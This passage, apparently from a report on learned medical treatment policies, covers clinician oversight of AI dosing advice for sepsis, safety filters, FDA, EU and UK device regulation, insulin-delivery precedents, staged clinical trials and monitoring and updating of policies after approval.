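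The experiment showed that doctors take the AI Clinician's advice into account. It didn't label any suggestion unsafe, so it couldn't show whether they can tell when the advice is bad. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The sepsis doctors in the 2025 simulation did far better, perhaps because they were specialists and the errors were extreme. A safety case therefore can't rely on the rate at which clinicians stopped bad advice in a different task.

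### The dilemma of useful advice

A policy can improve treatment only when it recommends something other than what the doctor was about to do, and in those cases her experience is a less reliable guide to whether the recommendation is right.

Suppose a patient is on 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Her doctor plans to raise it to 0.12, but the policy recommends 0.25. The doctor can't tell from that number alone whether the policy has found a pattern in thousands of records that no doctor could notice, or has grouped the patient with others who were ill in a different way.

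Habli and colleagues describe two unattractive options: doctors can take the time to reach their own decision, in which case the policy adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly. Festor and colleagues describe a related problem, the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system that is better on average may sometimes be wrong without giving users the context to tell when. Jia and colleagues' workflow follows the first option by requiring doctors to decide before they see the advice, which protects their independent judgement but saves them no time.

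The dilemma is more serious for some decisions than for others. A busy doctor may leave a dose unchanged after the patient has improved, and a reminder can prompt her to make a reduction that she immediately sees is sensible. She can also see that a jump from zero to 0.786 is dangerous without knowing the best dose. The hardest cases are in between, such as a dose of 0.25 instead of 0.12, and neither experiment tested whether doctors can judge those correctly.

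Clinicians report less trust in AI advice when patients are sicker. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from emergency departments and intensive care. Three quarters said they would trust AI advice for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one, and 79% agreed that over-reliance could harm patients. These are opinions about hypothetical advice, and the 2023 experiment showed that doctors' opinions can be a poor guide to what they do.

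Darla and colleagues propose introducing such systems for less ill patients first. That would give staff practice, but a good record with stable patients would be weak evidence that the systems are safe in septic shock, where doses are higher and mistakes do harm faster.

### Uncertainty, choices and automatic blocks

One proposed answer is to show how certain the policy is. If the screen gave 0.25 with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.40, the doctor would know that the records give little basis for choosing between the policy's dose and her own plan of 0.12. Festor and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it, and the 2023 experiment showed doses without ranges.

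The closest evidence comes from one of the four explanations in the 2025 simulation. That explanation described how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives. Unsafe advice didn't make doctors look more at the four explanations overall. A range also wouldn't show the bias that comes from doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose.

The policy could instead offer several acceptable doses and let the doctor choose. This would often summarize what it has learned more accurately, since two very different doses can have almost the same estimated value. The doctor could also use facts that the policy lacks. Habli and colleagues mention fluid that a patient loses without any electronic record, which could make a policy recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen with fluid. If the policy also listed a lower fluid rate as acceptable, the doctor could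 choose that.

Neither experiment tested a list of options. The closest comparison is the group in the 2023 study that saw the range of other doctors' doses, and their own doses didn't change significantly. Doctors would also face the same dilemma whenever their own plan wasn't on the list. A list wide enough to include almost everything doctors do would rarely help them.

A third answer, *blocking the worst doses automatically*, has the strongest case for hazards that a computer can define exactly. A working filter with correct dose data would stop all 170 of the repaired policy's large jumps, where doctors might miss about 29. It would also add a barrier that the sepsis safety case lacks, outside both the model and the doctor's judgement. Neither experiment included a filter, so the evidence for this comes from the filter's logic and from tests on records. Doctors would still need a way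 to override the filter in an emergency, and each override would again depend on their judgement.

A filter would catch mainly the extreme doses that doctors already recognise best. It can't determine whether 0.25 is better than 0.12, so the doctor would still have to make those decisions. She might also check less carefully if she assumed that any dose the filter allowed was safe. A hospital that wanted to count both the filter and the doctor in its safety case would need to repeat the simulation with the filter on, using unsafe doses just inside the filter's limits.

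## Regulation, technical standards and clinical trials

A hospital can write a safety case for its own use of a policy, but a company that wants to sell a policy usually has to satisfy a regulator as well. The regulator's requirements depend largely on how much the policy does before a person can intervene. The table shows the usual regulatory position for a norepinephrine policy. EU device classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk).

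| Authority | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Generates hypotheses for researchers | Not a medical device | Not a medical device |
| Advises a clinician | A device, unless it meets four conditions | Probably class III, because a wrong dose could kill |
| Sets the pump, supervised or alone | A device, with extra guidance on automatic control | Class III |

### Advice that counts as a medical device

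The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software has to meet all of them:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors or laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a published guideline.
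3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A policy like the AI Clinician would probably fail the third and fourth conditions. It might also fail the first, because FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern. In one FDA example, software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings is a device. FDA recognises a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and the AI Clinician's four-hourly summaries fall somewhere along it.

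The third condition excludes software that gives a specific treatment instruction. In January 2026, FDA said it wouldn't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That might cover a program that suggests one antibiotic, but not the AI Clinician, because several doses of norepinephrine are often reasonable.

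The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for any policy that treats septic shock. FDA doesn't accept that a clinician can independently review a recommendation when a decision is time-critical, because she is unlikely to have enough time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Offering her several acceptable doses would help meet the third condition but not the fourth.

FDA does not define "time-critical" as a number of hours, so developers have to work from its examples. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and lists several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt. A sepsis alarm is a device, and so is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, although software that makes a longer-range prediction from the same data might not be regulated. Norepinephrine advice for the hypothetical 70 kg patient is much closer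 to the sepsis alarm than to the daily fluid list.

Whether a program counts as a device also depends on what its developer discloses. One of FDA's examples is a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinical sites. It is still a device because the developer doesn't tell doctors enough about the inputs, the test data or the variables that influenced each recommendation.

The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought FDA had added conditions that weren't in the law. The 2026 revision partly addresses their objection, but it hardly changes the regulatory status of a policy that doses vasopressors.

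Software that qualifies as a medical device has three main routes to market. A 510(k) submission shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires the most evidence. A surgical policy must go through this process because it analyses camera images and controls a machine that is already a medical device.

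### When the policy controls the pump

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust treatment in response. Its examples include systems that change fluid or vasoactive drug rates according to blood pressure, as a norepinephrine policy connected to a pump would.

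FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the highest and lowest dose, the rate of change, the total delivered over time, and how far the controlled variable overshoots. The total should include any drug the body hasn't yet responded to. These are much the same limits a safety filter would enforce, but FDA doesn't give values for them, apart from an example in which an anaesthesia machine must never deliver less than 21% oxygen.

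The device also needs a *fallback mode*, a planned behaviour for when automatic control fails. If the blood pressure sensor comes loose, for example, the pump might sound an alarm and continue at a preset rate. Designers must allow for the time a nurse needs to reach the bedside and take over. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the nurse to enter any doses given in the meantime, so that its record of the total dose is correct.

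A controller can also hide a patient's decline by keeping her blood pressure on target. Suppose the hypothetical patient starts to bleed internally. Over two hours, the pump keeps her pressure at 65 mm Hg by raising her norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.60 µg/kg/min. The pressure alarm never sounds, although the rising dose would have worried a nurse adjusting it by hand. FDA therefore wants the screen to show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and to warn staff when the device is approaching its limits. None of the four AI Clinician hazards covers this situation.

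Two more of FDA's concerns apply to learned policies. First, if doctors tested a dosing rule by changing the infusion once an hour, a manufacturer that wants to apply it more often has to consider how that could affect safety. A policy fitted to four-hour blocks would need the same scrutiny before it controlled a pump from minute to minute. Second, two automatic systems can interfere with each other. If one deepens a patient's anaesthesia, her blood pressure may fall, and the other may respond by giving more vasopressor.

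For devices that use machine learning, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data, and why the data represent the intended patients. But FDA states that the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency. A company developing a learned norepinephrine controller would therefore have a good checklist for the pump, the sensor and the alarms, but would have to work out with FDA how to test the policy itself.

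### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or above. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A separate rule puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III when their built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. An independent *notified body* must review the manufacturer's evidence for devices in class IIa or above, including a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring after release.

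The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs a notified body's review. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check that the training data are suitable, keep logs, declare the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to reject or reverse its output, and the provider has to make them aware of automation bias. The simulated-ward experiment with 38 doctors suggests that awareness alone wouldn't be enough to prevent this bias.

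These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a developer of a sepsis policy has to satisfy device law.

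Great Britain bases its device rules on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Those directives put much advisory software in the lowest class, where manufacturers assess it themselves. The UK regulator has proposed moving riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

In England, health IT must also meet two NHS clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs the system. Both organisations must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in risk management, and keep a hazard log and a safety case. DCB0160 is useful for learned policies because some hazards depend on the hospital. For example, a manufacturer can't know whether a ward charts its fluids two hours late.

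### Standards for risk, control and robots

Manufacturers in all these places use international standards to show that they have complied with the law. The most general, ISO 14971, covers risk management. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep checking after release.

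Under the repaired sepsis policy, an estimated 29 of 2,160 test patients (1.3%) would still receive a maximum jump in dose after the doctors' check, as calculated earlier. If one such jump in 20 caused serious harm, about 1 in 1,500 patients would be seriously harmed. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to compare that risk with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard doesn't supply.

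It does set an order for reducing risk. The manufacturer first tries to make the design safe, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings and training last. For dose jumps, that means correcting the policy, then adding a filter, then warning the doctor. A company that could have built the filter but only displayed a warning on the screen would have trouble defending that choice.

FDA recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, which covers automatic controllers, for alarms, logs, fallback modes and disturbances such as a change in another drug. The standard also requires the manufacturer to specify how the controlled variable responds. For example, if a nurse raises the target pressure from 58 to 65 mm Hg, the pressure might peak at 70 (an overshoot of 5) and settle at 64 after 12 minutes (a steady deviation of 1).

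These measures fit a policy that holds a target, but the AI Clinician has no target blood pressure. It aims to maximise survival at 90 days, so a dose that lets the pressure drift could still be right. Nobody can calculate its overshoot without first choosing a target pressure. A developer who wanted to use the standard could train a policy to hold a target that a doctor sets, which would also make its behaviour easier to check from hour to hour.

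IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. It covers the equipment, including hazards such as unintended movement and loss of power. A robot could meet the standard and still clip the wrong duct by correctly carrying out a bad command.

None of these standards specifies:

- the highest acceptable rate of unsafe steps
- who decides which steps are unsafe
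- how many records must support a recommended action
- whether an estimated value from past records counts as evidence of benefit
- how many trials without a failure a robot needs before it operates on a person

ISO 14971 applies to thermometers as well as ventilators, so a single acceptable rate of harm would make no sense. But a regulator can set numerical requirements for one type of device, and FDA has done so for part of the best-established automatic dosing system.

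### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the body over time, and too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. An automated insulin system combines a sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that typically sets a new dose every five minutes. In 2016, the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, the first system that both raised and lowered the background dose. Most still rely on users to enter their meals.

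Control-IQ, an insulin-dosing system that the FDA authorised in 2019, has built-in limits. Its algorithm predicts blood sugar 30 minutes ahead. In the original version, it stopped the background insulin if the prediction fell below 70 mg/dL. If the prediction rose above 180 mg/dL, it could give an extra dose of 60% of the calculated correction, up to 6 units, at most once an hour. It also accounted for earlier insulin that was still working. If the sensor signal was lost for long enough, the pump returned to the user's preset rate.

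In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers, which helped these systems reach patients sooner. Its 300 virtual patients, a third of them children and a third adolescents, respond differently to insulin. Its designers based it on detailed measurements of how glucose moves through the body after a meal, so it can predict the effect of doses that doctors wouldn't normally give. *ICU-Sepsis*, by contrast, summarises what happened under doctors' doses. Even so, the FDA accepted the insulin simulator only as a step towards human trials.

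In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to an ordinary pump with a sensor. Time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second. Nobody had severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the pump's infusion set failed, which shows that equipment as well as the algorithm can cause harm.

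FDA authorised Control-IQ's controller through the De Novo route and set *special controls*, the conditions that later devices of the same type must meet. These controls require clinical data from the intended users, a study of whether people can operate the device safely, secure communication, a record of doses, and safe treatment when a connection fails. FDA can also require data collection after release to look for rare harms. But the controls set no maximum rate of wrong doses, and they only require clinical performance that FDA determines to be "appropriate".

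The special controls for the glucose sensor are much more exact. For instance, when the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of its readings are within 40% of the true value. The test data also may not include any reading below 70 when the true value is above 180, or any reading above 180 when the true value is below 70.

The same form of rule could work for norepinephrine. It might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of recommendations change the dose by more than 0.2 µg/kg/min outside an emergency, and no cases in which the policy stops a high dose while blood pressure is below 60 mm Hg. These numbers are invented, and clinicians would have to choose the real ones. Doses are harder to score than sensor readings because no laboratory test measures the right dose, but a rule about sudden changes can be checked without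 such a test.

### Fixed rules and learning in insulin products

The core of a commercial insulin system is usually a control formula that engineers wrote. The system learns only the setting of that formula for each person, although it is often described as AI.

| System | Main control method | What it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Fixed rules applied to a predicted blood sugar | Little, because users and doctors enter the main settings |
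| MiniMed 670G | A formula based on the size, duration and trend of the error | Daily insulin needs, from recent days |
| Omnipod 5 | Repeated planning with a model of the body | Daily insulin needs, from recent pumps |
| iLet | Planning with a model, plus adaptive meal doses | Most doses, starting from body weight alone |

The iLet relies most on adaptation. In the *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), the Bionic Pancreas Research Group assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care. There were only about ten events in the iLet group and three in the usual-care group, so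 the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

Insulin dosing succeeded under conditions that are not all present in sepsis: a sensor reading every five minutes, a widely agreed target, and years of use by the same person. Blood pressure in intensive care is measured at least as often and has a roughly agreed target, but neither is true of survival at 90 days. The insulin record therefore supports automatic control of blood pressure better than it supports a policy that chooses doses to maximise survival.

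### From silent running to a randomised trial

Clinical testing of a learned policy normally begins with *silent running*, in which the policy receives live data and produces recommendations that nobody caring for the patient sees. Without putting patients in additional danger, researchers can check whether laboratory results arrive in time, how often measurements are missing and how many large dose changes the policy recommends.

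In a silent trial, as in a test on old records, patients still receive the doses their doctors choose. A sepsis policy could therefore look safe in the trial and fail only in use, after its own first dose had put a patient in a state unlike those seen in the trial.

The next stage is early supervised use, in which a small number of clinicians see the advice and researchers watch closely. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the users and their training, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. Zhao would also record how long clinicians took to respond and when they were allowed to override the policy. If a filter blocked twenty doses in the first week, that would be an important result even if every patient did well.

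A *randomised trial* can then test whether patients benefit. If a policy cut mortality in septic shock from 40% to 35%, roughly the effect that the OVISS records suggested, a trial would need about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising individual patients could also make the two groups' treatment more similar, because doctors who learn from the policy's advice may use it for control patients too. Randomising whole units or hospitals can avoid this, but usually requires more patients.

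The trial should also count unsafe steps as a separate outcome, defined before the trial starts, because average mortality can hide harm from sudden dose changes.

Surgical researchers often use a different framework, IDEAL, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. A surgeon first tries a new technique on one or a few patients, then refines it on a small series. Several centres then try it while they agree on the technique and learn to perform it. A randomised trial makes sense only after that. A version for devices adds an initial stage of laboratory and animal work. SRT-H and the rabbit appendix robot are still at that stage.

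The framework suits surgery because both the robot and its supervisors change during early use. But it is hard to estimate the rate of rare injuries from a small series of operations. Twenty operations without a serious injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to 14%. Surgeons injure a main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so a robot would need about 1,000 operations without one to show that it does no worse.

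For low-risk decisions, researchers can randomise much more often. In a *micro-randomised trial*, they randomise at each opportunity whether a person receives an intervention, such as a prompt to take a walk. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of physical activity studies, with helping to establish the method, and notes that such trials often measure an immediate response instead of lasting health. An intensive care unit could conceivably randomise patients between two norepinephrine doses that its doctors consider equally acceptable and measure blood pressure soon afterwards, but it couldn't ethically randomise them to a jump in dose that the doctors think is dangerous.

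### Trials of learned treatment policies

Few learned treatment policies have been through any of these prospective stages, and the clearest examples also come from insulin dosing. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy, fitted to hospital records, that recommended insulin doses for 16 inpatients. The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

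The trial tested a reinforcement learning policy on patients but had no comparison group. Blood sugar often falls after admission, when staff control meals and adjust insulin daily, so the trial can't show how much of the drop the policy caused. With 16 patients, it could detect only common harms.

In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin controller and compared the two in 15 adults, who each used both. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Because the network copied a tested controller and ran within safety limits, the trial is better evidence on whether a network can replace engineered software than on whether it can discover better treatment.

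In the simulated-ward and prescribing experiments on sepsis, doctors saw AI advice but treated no real patients. No comparable published trial has shown that a learned fluid and vasopressor policy improves survival. In surgery, the strongest prospective result for a learned policy that cuts tissue is three operations completed out of four in live rabbits.

### Monitoring after release

Even a large trial doesn't test the policy on every kind of patient, so developers have to keep monitoring it afterwards. Zhao advises tracking the policy's recommendations, outcomes in different patient groups, overrides and data quality. A large change should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial.

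If a hospital's laboratory changed the unit in which it reports lactate, the policy's recommended doses could shift the same day. The hospital could set a trigger in advance, such as three large dose changes in a week, and switch the policy to silent running, where clinicians don't see its recommendations, until someone finds the cause.

If doctors override 30% of a policy's recommendations in the first month and 5% a year later, the policy may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking. Inserting test cases with obviously bad advice, as airport security does with images of weapons, would help distinguish these explanations, but a filter would have to keep the test doses from reaching any patient.

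### Changing a policy after approval

A developer will eventually want to retrain the policy, and the new version may behave differently from the one the regulator reviewed. In the United States, the developer can ask for permission in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan with the original submission, and the developer can then make each change described in the plan without a new submission (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

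The text it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into the same three parts. The table applies them to a hypothetical norepinephrine policy.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain once a year on new records, with the same drug, patients and dose limits |
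| Modification protocol | How to develop, test and release them | Release a version only if it makes no more large dose changes than the last one on a fixed set of test patients |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how to control the risks | New records may contain few doses that the policy didn't recommend, so check support before retraining |

A plan like this wouldn't cover adding vasopressin or treating children, because those changes go beyond what it describes. Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification, which would need a new assessment, if the provider specified it in advance and the notified body assessed it.

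Some researchers think these arrangements don't go far enough for systems that learn continuously. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, a 2026 news item from the publisher Frontiers, describes an analysis by Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues. They argue that regulators authorise a technology as the company submits it, but a surgical robot with AI could keep learning from operations. They want changes to licensing, device classes, compliance standards and monitoring, with surgeons still making the main decisions.

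The case for continued learning is that a frozen policy also becomes less safe as treatment changes. The AI Clinician learned from records that end in 2012, and its doses could be wrong for patients who now receive different drugs alongside norepinephrine. A surgical robot whose training data didn't include an unusual arrangement of bile ducts could learn from the first surgeon who dealt with one. If every update needed a new submission, companies might leave known faults in place to avoid the cost.

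Opponents of continual updating argue that trial evidence applies only to the version tested, so a trial of 3,000 patients doesn't establish the safety of a policy that has changed every night since. An update can also bring back an old fault, because a version with a higher estimated value may make more abrupt dose changes. If something goes wrong, investigators need to know which version chose the dose. Two hospitals whose copies have diverged can no longer rely on each other's safety records.

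A policy also affects the records later used to retrain it. Suppose doctors follow its advice for 900 of 1,000 patients. Only the other 100 patients then provide evidence about other doses, and they are unusual because their doctors saw a reason to disagree. Retraining on these records could reinforce the policy's existing recommendations without showing that they are right.

The dispute is easier to settle for particular kinds of learning. An insulin system that adjusts its settings for one user, within limits it can't change, gets useful feedback every day, and a trial can test the adjustment method itself. For a shared sepsis policy, each patient's survival is known only after 90 days, and a single death doesn't show whether the policy's dose was to blame. Updating the policy every night would add risk and provide almost no more information than retraining it in batches under a change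 plan, with the safety filter left alone and each version tested before release.

It is harder to decide how often surgical robots should update. A robot gets immediate feedback when it misses a grasp, so frequent learning could be very useful, but a bad update could injure the next patient within seconds. The robot can still record every operation and learn from it offline. The manufacturer can then test the new version on the bench and in simulation, including on cases that earlier versions got wrong, before any hospital installs it.
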